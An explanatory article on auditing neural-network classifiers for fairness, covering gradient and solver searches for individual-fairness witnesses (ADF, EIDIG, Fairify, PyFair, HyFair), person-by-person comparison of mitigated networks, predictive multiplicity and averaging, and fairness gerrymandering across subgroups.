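Suppose a man scores 0.62, his female copy scores 0.56 and the cut-off is 0.5. If each step lowers both scores by 0.04, the scores after two steps are 0.54 and 0.48. The pair is then a witness, because the scores are on opposite sides of the cut-off.

The local phase then searches for more cases near each one the global phase found. It mostly changes features that have little influence on either output, so that the two decisions stay different. In one example from the Adult census records, the global phase had raised a person's working week from 40 to 41 hours, along with other changes. The local phase changed it back to 40 and counted the result as a second case.

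On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, ADF found 47,644 cases, while AEQUITAS, an earlier tool that relies more on random search, found 2,930. These totals can be used to compare the tools, but not to estimate how many applicants a network treats unfairly, because many of the cases are nearly identical.

Many of the cases also describe invented people. In the same census example, the search changed a person's country code from "missing" to the code for an actual country. Moving an occupation code up by one replaces the person's job with the next job in the list, which may be nothing like it. Realistic changes are even harder to make in text. For networks that label online comments as toxic, ADF replaces words with supposed synonyms, and in one example it replaced the name of one ethnic group with that of another.

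*Efficient White-Box Fairness Testing through Gradient Search* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang) introduced a faster search tool called EIDIG. It reuses information from earlier steps in the global phase and recalculates gradients less often in the local phase. On average, it found 19% more cases than the previous best method and ran about 2.2 times as fast. Both tools need access to the network's internals. *MAFT* (2024) offers a version of gradient search that does not depend on the type of model, so a lender can use it on a network it can only query.

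### Retraining on the cases found

ADF and EIDIG can also help correct the network. The engineer picks 5% of the discovered cases at random, labels them by majority vote, adds them to the original training data and retrains the network. The table shows how retraining with ADF's cases changed the share of randomly generated people whose prediction changes when their protected attribute is changed.

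| Dataset and attribute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, age | 10.9% | 2.3% |
| Adult, race | 9.8% | 6.2% |
| Adult, sex | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| Bank marketing, age | 4.6% | 1.2% |
| German Credit, age | 27.9% | 12.1% |
| German Credit, sex | 7.7% | 3.9% |

The reductions averaged 57%, ranging from 37% for race to 79% for age, both on the Adult data. The EIDIG paper reports an average reduction of 80%, with a limited loss of accuracy.

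The new labels are a weak point because nobody knows whether an invented applicant would have repaid. The vote is a guess, and it can pass on the bias of whatever does the voting. The sampled rate also can't show whether retraining removed the rare cases, so checking for them requires a more systematic search.

### Asking a solver for a witness

Constraint solvers can search every possible input without trying each one. A solver takes a set of equations and inequalities and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) describes two identical copies of a network in this form and uses a solver to look for a pair of inputs, one for each copy, that differ only in the protected attribute but produce different decisions. Any such pair is a witness, and a proof that none exists certifies the network as fair in this narrow sense.

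The search is difficult because there are so many cases to check. The networks use a common type of neuron called a ReLU, which outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Each neuron is therefore either on or off, and n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. An unaided solver, given 30 hours per network, reached an answer for only one of 25 networks.

Fairify shrinks the problem by dividing the possible inputs into regions and simplifying the network separately for each. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − 3b + 1, and in a certain region a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 1 and 2. The largest possible sum is 2 − 3 + 1 = 0, so the neuron is always off there, and Fairify can delete it without changing any decision. In one region of an Adult network, this removed 86% of the neurons.

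If the solver still runs out of time, Fairify also deletes neurons that stayed off for 1,000 simulated people and whose signals look weak. This can change the network slightly, so the resulting certificate covers only the simplified version, which the lender would have to deploy to benefit.

Given half an hour per network, Fairify found a witness in 19 of the 25 and fully certified none. One witness was a pair of 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week. Few lenders will ever meet such an applicant, so a team that presents this pair as evidence can expect colleagues to object. Fairify lets the user limit the search to plausible people, such as those with at least a high-school education who work in sales.

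Fairify's results for individual regions also show that finding one witness reveals little about how common witnesses are. For two networks trained on German Credit, with sex as the protected attribute, Fairify settled all 201 regions. Both networks fail the test, although one had witnesses in 195 regions and the other in only 2. A region counts as unfair if it contains a single witness, so even the worse network can have few witnesses overall. A later study found that random swaps changed that network's decision only 1.9% of the time.

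*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) computes the percentage of individuals whose decisions are provably unaffected by the protected attribute. A lender can act on that percentage more easily than on a yes-or-no answer about whether the network is fair.

### Joining two copies of a network

*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) combines a solver with ordinary runs of the network. Its tool, PyFair, extends an earlier program called PyCT. PyCT runs a network on an input and records which neurons were on or off as a set of inequalities. It then changes one of the inequalities, uses the solver to find an input that satisfies the new set, and runs the network again.

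The worked example is a small network with two input features, x (protected) and y (unprotected), three hidden neurons and a yes/no output. PyCT starts with a person (0, 5). The first hidden neuron computes x − y, which is −5, so the neuron is off. Switching it on while keeping y at 5 requires x to be greater than 5, and the solver returns 6. The decision for (6, 5) differs from the decision for (0, 5), so the pair is a witness.

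This search can change only the protected attribute of the person it was given. If it finds nothing for people with y = 5, there may still be a witness at y = 2. PyFair removes this limit by joining two copies of the network into one larger network with three inputs, x, y and x′. The first layer computes

copy 1: W_P x + W_N y + b
copy 2: W_P x′ + W_N y + b,

where W_P holds the original weights for the protected features, W_N those for the other features, and b the constants. The copies share y and nothing else, and no later layer mixes them. A final step compares their decisions and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. An input for which the joined network outputs 1, with x ≠ x′, is therefore a witness for the original network, and every witness corresponds to such an input.

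PyFair starts the joined network at (0, 5, 0), which describes the same person twice. The network now has six hidden neurons, each with an on/off condition. Switching on the first neuron requires x − y > 0. To meet this condition, the solver returns (1, 0, 2), but both versions of the person get the same decision. PyFair works through further combinations, some of which are impossible. In the seventh round the solver returns (1, 2, 0), and the people (1, 2) and (0, 2) get different decisions. The solver found y = 2 itself, so the auditor no longer has to supply the right person.

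PyFair proves that no witness exists if it checks every combination without finding one, but not if it stops early. The proof covers the network and the permitted inputs as the formulas describe them, and it ignores rounding errors in the software that runs the network.

### What PyFair found in ordinary networks

Huang and colleagues tested the single-input search, PyCT, on Fairify's 25 networks, starting from up to 1,500 people for each. PyCT found witnesses in 23 networks and Fairify in 19. PyCT alone succeeded on five networks, and Fairify alone on one.

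This comparison favours PyCT because Fairify had only half an hour per network, whereas PyCT ran 30 processes in parallel and took ten hours to find one of its witnesses. Biswas and Rajan had already found witnesses in three more of the networks by giving Fairify an hour and smaller regions. The two tools are better seen as complementary.

Random sampling missed unfair treatment that PyCT and Fairify found. Huang and colleagues measured a sampled rate for each network by drawing 100 people from the data, changing each one's protected attribute at random, and repeating this 100 times. The rate was 0% in six networks. PyCT and Fairify both found witnesses in four of these, all trained on the bank marketing data with age as the protected attribute, and Fairify alone found one in a fifth. No one has established whether the sixth has a witness.

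Zero changed decisions in 10,000 random swaps suggest a true rate below about 0.03%, yet in one of the bank networks PyCT found a case after testing only 13 inputs. These results are hard to reconcile unless the decision changes only at ages that random sampling rarely draws, such as extreme ones. An auditor should look at the ages involved before treating such a case as serious.

Using the joined network, PyFair searched over several protected attributes at once and found witnesses in 15 of 17 networks. One of the two exceptions was the German Credit network where Fairify had found witnesses in 2 of 201 regions. PyFair therefore missed witnesses there, and its failure to find one is not evidence of fairness.

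All of these networks are small, with 10 to 318 neurons. The language models that some employers use to screen applicants are far too large for such solvers, so auditors have to test them by sampling, as Karvonen and Marks did when they changed the names on résumés.

### Witnesses that survive retraining

Huang and colleagues then tested whether retraining on discovered cases removes every witness. They used a network trained on Adult and three retrained versions of it, one made with ADF and two with EIDIG. The two EIDIG versions differ in how often EIDIG recalculated gradients during its local phase.

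| Network | Sampled rate | Time to find a witness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.33% | 8.5 hours |
| Retrained with ADF | 2.61% | 6.8 hours |
| Retrained with EIDIG, gradients updated every five steps | 1.00% | 4.4 hours |
| Retrained with EIDIG, gradients not updated | 1.24% | 6.1 hours |

Retraining cut the sampled rate by 72% to 89%, but PyFair still found a witness in every network. It found them faster after retraining, although with one run per network this may be chance.

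Retraining was unlikely to remove every witness, because these networks take race, age and sex as inputs. If an attribute affects the scores of people close to the threshold at all, it will probably change the decision for someone, at least among all the people a solver can invent. Retraining shrinks that effect without eliminating it. The surviving witness is therefore a reason not to call the network free of discrimination, but the fall in the sampled rate is better evidence of what retraining did for applicants.

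The experiment also provides no direct evidence about methods that close gaps between groups. ADF and EIDIG target exactly the fault that PyFair searches for, and witnesses still remained. There is less reason to expect a method that targets approval rates to remove them, but testing this would require running the search on a network mitigated that way.

An engineer can guarantee that a network passes by setting all its weights on the protected attribute to zero. Huang and colleagues did this to five German Credit networks, with age as the attribute, to see whether PyFair could prove that no witnesses existed. It succeeded for two of them within the half-hour limit, one in 40 seconds and one with two seconds left, and ran out of time on the other three. Age could not affect the output of any of these networks, so a proof can take more than half an hour even in the easiest case. A successful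 proof also doesn't rule out discrimination, because the network can still use proxies for age.

### Measuring how far treatment varies

The attribute-change test gives only two possible results for each person, so a score that moves from 0.49 to 0.51 counts the same as one that moves from 0.1 to 0.9. In *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) instead create a version of the person for every value of the protected attributes and count how many clearly different scores the network gives those versions. A network is k-discriminant if it gives k such scores to versions of the same person.

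In practice they divide the scores into 20 bands, each 0.05 wide. If five versions of an applicant score 0.42, 0.44, 0.58, 0.71 and 0.73, the scores fall into three bands and k is 3. The count shows how arbitrary the treatment is, but not how far apart the scores are. Two versions give k = 2 whether they score 0.1 and 0.9 or 0.49 and 0.51, so an auditor should also report the range of scores.

Their tool, HyFair, first uses a solver to find a pair of versions whose scores differ as much as possible. It then uses simulated annealing, the same kind of search as in NeuFair, to find people with the highest k. On the 12 Adult networks, the highest k averaged between 16.5 and 20, so for some people the protected attributes alone could move the score across most of its range. Such extremes were rare. In one network, the search found 2,245 discriminatory cases on average, and only about four of them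 reached the maximum of 19 bands.

Some of these versions could not exist. For example, changing every man in the Adult data to a woman would create women whose relationship to the household is "husband". Akash and colleagues use simple rules to exclude some of these combinations but accept that others get through. The rules also make the test depend on someone's judgment about which other features should change along with sex.

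Akash and colleagues also retrained 18 of the networks on cases the search had found, then searched them again. They report that retraining reduced the number of cases but often raised the maximum k, though their results for individual networks are more mixed. The number of cases fell in 12 networks and rose in 6. The maximum k rose in 6, fell in 4 and stayed the same in 8, several of which were already at or near the limit. In one bank marketing network, discriminatory cases fell from 1,608 to 264, but the maximum k rose from 6 to 9, meaning that the worst-affected person's treatment depended on age in more ways than before.

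They had more success with rules that stop the network from deciding certain cases. A decision tree learns which combinations of features, such as working hours and marital status, go with a high k, and the system declines to score people who match. In one Adult network, this cut the share of search steps that found a discriminatory case from 71% to 0.3%. In another, the share rose from 53% to 69%. A lender using such rules would also need a fair way to decide the cases the network declines.

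Akash and colleagues left two bank networks out of HyFair's search because the solver had certified them as fair, although Fairify had found violations in both during the same experiment. They acknowledge that certification depends on the time limit and the starting point, so a HyFair certificate is more like an unsuccessful search than a proof.

### Running the search on a mitigated network

After closing a gap between groups, a team should start its search with real applicants. It can run each applicant through both the base model and the mitigated network with every value of the protected attribute, instead of a single random one. Suppose that among 10,000 applicants, the decision depends on the attribute for 300 under the base model and 200 under the mitigated network, and that 120 people are in both sets. Mitigation then removed 180 cases and created 80 new ones. If the team reported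 only the fall from 300 to 200, readers wouldn't know about the 80 new cases.

Gradient search or a solver can then look for rarer cases, within limits that keep the invented people plausible. Someone who knows the applicants should review the cases found. The report should state whether each search found a case, proved that none exists, or ran out of time, because readers easily mistake an unfinished search for proof that there are none. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) points out that even a finished proof does not change the network. Other methods build the guarantee into training or repair.

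If a network does not take the protected attribute as an input, the team has to vary other features too, and so has to choose a similarity measure. Fairify accepts simple measures, such as treating two people as similar if their ages are within five years of each other or if they differ only in marital status.

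## Checking whom mitigation affected and whether chance decided it

An auditor has to compare networks person by person to find out whose decisions mitigation changed and whether a second training run would have changed the same ones. A search for unfairness witnesses does not show this, because it only finds people whose decision depends on a protected attribute.

### Comparing two networks person by person

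In the first lending example, the base network approves 56 of the 100 applicants in group A and 30 of the 100 in group B. Suppose two mitigated networks both approve 43 people in each group.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, approval became refusal | 13 | 20 |
| Group A, refusal became approval | 0 | 7 |
| Group B, approval became refusal | 0 | 7 |
| Group B, refusal became approval | 13 | 20 |
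| Decisions changed | 26 | 54 |

Both networks satisfy demographic parity exactly, with identical approval rates, and they could also have the same accuracy. But the second network changed more than twice as many decisions as the first. Of its 54 changes, 40 narrowed the gap in approval rates and 14 widened it.

To fill in such a table, the auditor needs both networks' decisions about the same held-out people, and those people's groups, but not outcomes or network weights. Krco and colleagues built FRAME around this comparison. Its checks cover how many decisions changed, in which direction, how approval rates changed, what the affected people have in common, and which subgroups mitigation did not help. One way to find what the affected people have in common is to train a small decision tree to predict whose decision changed. If the tree splits first on marital status, the team needs to explain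 why marital status helps predict who was affected.

Both networks should run on the same hardware with the same settings, because differences in arithmetic alone can flip a decision. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, kept a language model's weights fixed and switched to slightly less precise multiplication. Of 204,204 decisions, 41 flipped on one graphics processor and 39 on another, and about 22 flipped on both. That is about one decision in 5,000 on each processor, which rarely matters. Compressing a larger model to 8-bit numbers mattered much more, raising the share of people it selected in an employment task from 45% to 54%.

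### Similar scores, different people

Krco and colleagues trained a neural network on each of five tabular datasets and corrected it with five methods aimed at demographic parity. Four appeared earlier: the reductions method, adversarial debiasing, group thresholds and the reject option. The fifth, LFR (learning fair representations), transforms the records before training so that they reveal less about group membership. They tuned the methods to similar accuracy and fairness where possible. On the Adult census records, LFR, adversarial debiasing and the reject option had 82% to 83% accuracy and approval-rate ratios of 90% to 93%. The reductions method had a similar ratio but only 77% accuracy.

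For each dataset, they then divided the number of people whose decision every method changed by the number whose decision at least one method changed. This overlap was below 9% on all five datasets, and they found the same for methods aimed at equalised odds.

This is a strict measure. If five methods each change 100 decisions, and all five share 33 of them but no others are shared, the overlap is 33/(33 + 5 × 67), or 9%. The overlap also falls when some methods change far fewer decisions than others. On a dataset of credit-card holders, the reject option changed 0.4% of decisions and the reductions method 18.4%, so the overlap could be at most about 2%, even if the reductions method changed every decision that the reject option did. Still, the result shows that many people's outcomes depended on the choice of method. A team choosing between two methods should compute the overlap for that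 pair, which may be much higher.

Krco and colleagues also ran each method ten times. The table gives the percentage of all decisions that differed from the base network's.

| Method | Adult, average run | Adult, all ten runs | COMPAS, average run | COMPAS, all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject option | 11.17 | 11.17 | 13.64 | 13.64 |
| Group thresholds | 8.57 | 8.49 | 15.98 | 13.52 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 11.55 | 4.15 | 16.54 | 1.51 |
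| LFR | 11.66 | 2.40 | 24.51 | 3.25 |
| Reductions | 18.89 | 0.06 | 31.12 | 29.70 |

Adversarial debiasing changed 11.55% of the Adult decisions in an average run, but only 4.15% changed in all ten runs. A fairly stable method could produce these figures. If 13% of people each had an 89% chance of a changed decision in any one run, an average run would change about 11.6% of decisions, and about 4% would change in all ten. Counting how many of the ten runs changed each person's decision would show how stable the method is. The share changed in every run is less informative because it can only fall as runs are added.

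The 0.06% for the reductions method is probably because it chooses a classifier at random for each decision. The method's results on COMPAS were oddly stable by comparison, and Krco and colleagues do not explain why.

The reject option had a perfect record because it contains no randomness of its own and every run started from the same base network. But if a lender retrained that network, some applicants would move into the band near the threshold and others would move out of it.

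Most methods changed the predictions that the base network was least sure about, which makes sense because a small shift in score is enough to flip them. The methods also seemed to affect different kinds of people. On Adult, a simple linear model could tell the women affected only by LFR from those affected only by adversarial debiasing, scoring 0.95 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It relied mostly on marital status, relationship and education. But when the researchers retrained the methods, the distinguishing features changed. A team therefore cannot predict whom a method will affect from its past behaviour, and has to examine the particular network it plans to deploy.

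### The direction of the changes

On Adult, more than 37% of the reductions method's changes and 15% of LFR's worked against parity, by refusing a woman or approving a man. Krco and colleagues point out that such changes may be side effects of keeping the model accurate. Even so, a woman who is refused a loan because of a correction meant to help women is owed an explanation.

The methods also closed the gap at very different levels. The favourable prediction on Adult is a high income, and the networks made it at these rates:

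| Network | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 27.9% | 8.8% |
| LFR | 17.4% | 17.9% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 14.5% | 14.1% |
| Reject option | 9.3% | 8.8% |

LFR doubled the women's rate. The reject option did not change it and cut the men's rate by two thirds, which is pure levelling down. On four of the five datasets, the reject option left the disadvantaged group's rate unchanged to two decimal places. The version of the reject option described earlier also approves disadvantaged people inside the band, so this result may not apply to it.

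A lender with money for a fixed number of loans, or an employer with a fixed number of posts, can use only some of these networks without adjustment. *Reranking individuals* (2024) warns that different approval rates also distort comparisons of accuracy. One solution is to adjust the cut-offs so that the networks all approve the same number of people before comparing them.

A team can also limit the number of changed decisions from the start. *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (2024) describes a method that multiplies each of the base model's scores by a learned factor while leaving most decisions unchanged. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) examines how much a limited number of changes can achieve. For a given number of changes, the ratio of approval rates is highest when all the changes are of one kind, either approving people in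 the disadvantaged group or refusing people in the other. In the lending example, ten extra approvals in group B raise the ratio from 54% to 71%, ten refusals in group A raise it to 65%, and five of each raise it to 69%.

The better choice depends on the sizes of the groups. If group B had 1,000 applicants instead of 100, ten more approvals would raise its rate by only one percentage point, and refusing people in group A would narrow the gap with far fewer changes. So a limit on the number of changes can encourage levelling down. The result also takes no account of accuracy. Krco and colleagues see value in making few changes mainly when experts have already validated the base model, and preserving decisions that nobody has checked seems to have little value.

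### Separating mitigation from an ordinary retraining

Retraining a network with a different random seed changes some decisions even without mitigation, because the seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training records. Two seeds can produce networks that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

A comparison of one base network with one mitigated network mixes the two causes. To separate them, the engineer can train ten base networks and ten mitigated ones, and count how many approve each applicant. Four applicants might look like this:

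| Applicant | Base networks approving | Mitigated networks approving | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Mitigation changed the decision |
| 2 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | Chance decided before and after |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | Mitigation brought chance in |
| 4 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Mitigation took chance out |

If the auditor had only one network of each kind, applicant 2 would appear to be affected by mitigation about half the time. Krco and colleagues compared every corrected network with a single base network, so their counts for methods that retrain probably include some people like applicant 2.

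Ten runs give only a rough estimate of each applicant's chance of approval. Someone whom 74% of all possible networks would approve still has a 5% chance of being approved in all ten.

### How a fairness limit can create a tie

One might expect a fairness requirement to reduce multiplicity, since it rules some models out. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, argue that it can do the opposite. They use two measures. Ambiguity is the share of people about whom at least two of the m competing models disagree. The spread of scores is the standard deviation of one person's scores across the models,

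s = √( Σ (fᵢ − f̄)² / (m − 1) ),

where fᵢ is the score from model i and f̄ is the person's average score. An applicant who scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 has a spread of 0.46. One who scores 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48 has a spread of 0.02. Both count fully towards ambiguity at a cut-off of 0.5, although the models differ far more about the first.

Their explanation of how multiplicity can grow uses a single cut-off for everyone. If the cut-off is so low that the lender approves every applicant, or so high that it approves none, both groups have the same error rates. The gap between the groups therefore rises and falls between these extremes, and it may be large near the most accurate cut-off. In their example, the most accurate cut-off on a one-dimensional feature is 0, where the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates is 0.15. Limiting that average to 0.10 rules out this cut-off.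 The best remaining choices are one cut-off below 0 and one above it, which are equally accurate and equally fair. Everyone between them gets a different decision depending on which one the engineer picks.

The limit rules out the single best model and leaves a tie for second place among models the engineer could already have chosen. An exact tie requires a particular symmetry in the data, but a near-tie is enough in practice because a test set of ordinary size cannot distinguish it from an exact tie.

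### How far fair models can disagree

Long and colleagues also prove that fairness and accuracy together put only a loose limit on ambiguity. Suppose m models each make errors on a share ε of people, and "fair" means equally accurate for every group. Then there is a set of m perfectly fair models with an ambiguity of

min(100%, mε).

For example, five models could each be wrong about 10% of each group. In a group of 100, the first is wrong about applicants 1 to 10, the second about applicants 11 to 20, and so on. Every model has 90% accuracy in every group, yet 50% of people receive conflicting decisions, and with ten such models everyone does. The same construction satisfies equalised odds if each model spreads its errors evenly over people who would repay and people who would not.

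This is a worst case that allows models of any form, however contrived. Ambiguity can never exceed mε, because two models can disagree about someone only if one of them is wrong. Chance can therefore decide fewer predictions when the models are more accurate.

In the instance with ten models, any two of them agree about 80% of people, even though ambiguity is 100%. Singh and Castillo (2026) prove in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* that this is the lowest average agreement possible for ten models with 10% errors. An audit should therefore report agreement between pairs of models along with ambiguity, which keeps growing as the auditor trains more models.

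### What happened in the student data

To test whether mitigation raises multiplicity in practice, Long and colleagues trained ten models with different seeds and applied the same correction to each. In their main example, the models predicted students' performance and mostly agreed before correction. After correction with the reductions method, predictions stayed consistent for roughly half of the students, but for about 20% they became comparable to a coin flip. The base model was a random forest, and the other experiments used boosted trees and logistic regression, so none tested a neural network.

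Ordinary measures did not show this. On data from a Brazilian college entrance exam, mitigation cut the average equalised-odds gap from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. But the spread of scores shrank for the more stable half of the students and grew sharply for the rest. One method, Leveraging, avoided most of the problem, and its models agreed on 90% of the people.

The plots probably overstate the increase, because they compare different kinds of scores. The reductions method gives most people a score near 0 or 1, and the reject option outputs only yes or no. If two base models score the same student 0.48 and 0.52, the decision already depends on the seed, but the spread is tiny. If the corrected models score that student 0.02 and 0.98, the spread is huge, but the decision is no less stable than before. Strict and lenient fairness limits also produced almost the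 same spread, which suggests that the method's way of producing scores mattered more than how much fairness it enforced. Counting flipped decisions before and after correction, as in the table of four applicants, would avoid this problem.

### Evidence from deep networks and from a prison system

Nobody yet seems to have repeated this before-and-after comparison on large networks. The closest evidence comes from studies that cover part of the question.

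In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 deep networks on medical images without any fairness mitigation. Within each set of 50 networks, only the random starting weights of the last layer differed. The share of images on which the networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for blood cells to 50% for one network design on breast ultrasound, which had only 546 training images. Larger networks were more stable when they were also more accurate. On breast ultrasound, a larger design raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1% and the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed by 12.8 percentage points. Deep networks therefore don't always make arbitrary predictions, but training on a small dataset can cause them to.

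Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, come closer to testing the effect of fairness, using networks with one hidden layer and data on 2,779 job applicants. They collected 20 networks with similar accuracy, then 20 with similar accuracy and similar fairness. The networks in the second set disagreed with one another more. Fairness was used to select the networks but not to train them, so the result supports Long and colleagues only indirectly. Varying the features and training settings also produced more disagreement than changing only the seed, which shows that changing only the seed understates multiplicity.

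Gaps between groups also vary from run to run. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six versions of a speech model that differed only in their random seed, and found that the size of the gaps between ethnic groups differed among them. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, the spread between runs was 2.7 times as wide as the margin of error calculated from a single run.

The main counter-evidence comes from Singh and Castillo, who studied a tool that prisons in Catalonia use to assess the risk of reoffending. They found 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and similarly small error gaps between groups. The models weighted the features quite differently, but on average two models gave the same prediction for 91% of people, and all 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70%. If models are wrong about 35% of the time, roughly the error rate of the unconstrained models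 on test data, the average agreement between pairs could in principle be as low as 54%.

Disagreement was concentrated near the cut-off. Singh and Castillo suggest that the disagreement was limited partly because they had imposed other requirements, such as that progress in rehabilitation must never raise a person's risk score. Requirements with a reason behind them may therefore reduce arbitrariness where a group statistic alone does not. But these were sparse linear models, and neural networks can differ from one another in far more ways.

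### Averaging many models

The remedy that Long and colleagues propose is to train many corrected models and use their average score. If two engineers each average m models from the same random training procedure, the chance that their averages for a given person differ by ν or more is at most

4 exp(−ν²m/2).

This bound falls exponentially as m grows, but slowly at first. With 30 models and ν = 0.1, it is above 1 and so guarantees nothing. Getting it down to 5% takes about 880 models. In the experiments, however, 30 models on the Brazilian data and 17 on a US high-school dataset were enough to reduce the spread for the least stable people to the uncorrected models' level.

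A second theorem, about decisions, assumes that few people have an average score near 0.5, which leaves out many of the people for whom chance mattered most. If 60% of possible networks would approve an applicant, and each gives a clear yes or no, an average of 30 networks approves that applicant about 90% of the time. If only half would, the outcome after averaging is still close to a coin flip.

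Averaging does not guarantee fairness either. Suppose three networks each approve 5 of 10 people in group A and 5 of 10 in group B, and the lender follows the majority. In group A, all three approve the same 5 people, so the majority approves 5. In group B, the networks approve different people, so that 7 people get two approvals each and an eighth gets one. The majority then approves 7, which creates a gap of 20 percentage points between the groups even though each network approved both at the same rate. Long and colleagues found that their averages stayed fair in practice, but a team has to measure this for its own averages.

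Averaging may require too much training to be practical. If the reductions method needs 50 training runs to produce one classifier, averaging 30 classifiers takes 1,500 runs. Ganesh and colleagues give the example of a recruitment company that assesses video interviews and could not practically train enough models even to measure multiplicity. Singh and Castillo add that an average of many models is harder to explain to the people affected by its decisions.

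*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes an ensemble that abstains when a prediction would be arbitrary. Lockfisch and colleagues made a prediction only when every network in a set of two, five or ten agreed, and left the other cases to experts. This generally made predictions more stable and more accurate, but it could not catch errors that all the networks shared, and those errors persisted in the chest X-rays. A lender using such a rule would also have to check whether one group's applications went to manual review more often, and how the reviewers treated them.

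Singh and Castillo prefer to give each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces, because they hold that doubt should favour the accused. Compared with their ordinary models, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated as risks from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. Accuracy rose from 65% to 71%. Part of that gain probably arose because the training data contained too many reoffenders, which made the models overestimate risk. A higher cut-off might have achieved much the same. The rule suits punishment better than lending, where approving everyone whom at least one model rates as safe would put more people into debts they cannot repay.

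### Whether arbitrariness is itself unfair

Krco and colleagues argue that choosing arbitrarily among equally good corrections also means choosing arbitrarily whom the correction makes worse off. A man who loses a loan so that the groups' rates match can fairly ask why it was him. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) goes further and suggests that arbitrariness is so common that fairness and accuracy figures deserve little weight in practice. This seems too strong, because a gap of 20 percentage points that appears under every seed is a fact about how the system treats the groups, even if the individuals affected vary.

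The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman take a different view. In Lockfisch and colleagues' summary, they hold that an isolated arbitrary decision is wrong only if the person has some other right to a reasoned one. Lockfisch and colleagues think patients do have such a right, because they are entitled to consistent, evidence-based treatment. Creel and Hellman worry mainly about one arbitrary system being used across a whole sector, because it shuts the same people out everywhere.

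On this view, averaging can make matters worse. If 40% of possible networks would approve an applicant, and five lenders each train one network independently, the applicant has a 92% chance of being approved by at least one lender. If each lender instead averages many such networks, all five will refuse. Averaging helps applicants who want a predictable answer from a single lender, but when every lender does it, an applicant refused by one will be refused by the rest.

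Multiplicity is also useful because some of the equally accurate models may have smaller gaps between groups, and a team can look for those without giving up accuracy. Ganesh and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue for a duty to search for less discriminatory algorithms. Singh and Castillo searched among models at most one percentage point worse than the best and held the largest error gap between groups to 5 points on test data, a modest improvement on the ordinary models' gap of about 6. Such a search also gives the team a reason for its choice of model, but not for each decision about people near the cut-off.

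### When unequal arbitrariness may be discrimination

Ganesh and colleagues examine the question under Canadian law, using a hypothetical employer whose engineers build two hiring models with equal accuracy and equal selection rates. The models recommend the same candidates from the majority but different candidates from an ethnic minority. A rejected minority candidate sues the employer.

Canadian courts ask whether the person has a protected characteristic, whether they suffered an adverse impact, and whether the characteristic was a factor in it. Adverse impact is the difficult part to show, because minority candidates are as likely to be hired under either model. Ganesh and colleagues argue that unpredictability is itself a burden. Candidates who cannot foresee how a model will evaluate them cannot tell which jobs to apply for or which qualifications to acquire, and an update may invalidate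 what they have learned about it. They conclude that if the burden falls more heavily on one group, courts should treat it as discrimination unless the employer can justify it.

Arbitrariness that falls equally on all groups would not count, even if it excluded the same people from jobs at every employer in a sector. They suggest competition law for that case. They cite no court ruling on either point, so the argument remains untested, and the answers may differ under other countries' laws.

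A team can still measure how mitigation changed the consistency of predictions for each group. For each person, it can compute how often two of the ten mitigated networks agree, then average this within each group and compare the averages with those for the base networks. In Ganesh and colleagues' data on job applicants, predictions were less consistent for women than for men.

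## Checking subgroups and the people the data left out

An auditor who compares two groups in a dataset can miss unfairness towards smaller groups within them and towards people missing from the dataset, so each needs a separate check.

### How parity by sex and by race can hide a refused subgroup

Suppose a lender receives 50 applications each from Black men, Black women, white men and white women. It approves every Black man and every white woman, and rejects everyone else.

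| | Men | Women | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50% |
| White applicants | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50% |
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% | |

A lender can satisfy demographic parity exactly for both sex and race while refusing every Black woman and every white man. It can also satisfy equal opportunity for both attributes if half the people in each of the four combinations of sex and race would repay. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to introduce the term, which comes from the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

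This result can occur unintentionally. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations after applying standard training methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites later tests in which reweighting, adversarial debiasing and post-processing often met their targets for single attributes but left substantial gaps between subgroups defined by combinations of attributes.

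Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten yes/no attributes give 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 records would leave about ten people in each on average. Kearns and colleagues therefore weight each subgroup's gap by its size and require, for every subgroup,

(subgroup's share of all people) × |subgroup's approval rate − overall approval rate| ≤ γ.

For the Black women in the table, the left side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The weighting allows many subgroups' violations to be estimated from a dataset of ordinary size, but it also gives small subgroups little influence. If the lender refused everyone in a subgroup that makes up 1% of applicants, the left side would be only 0.005, which is within a limit of 0.01.

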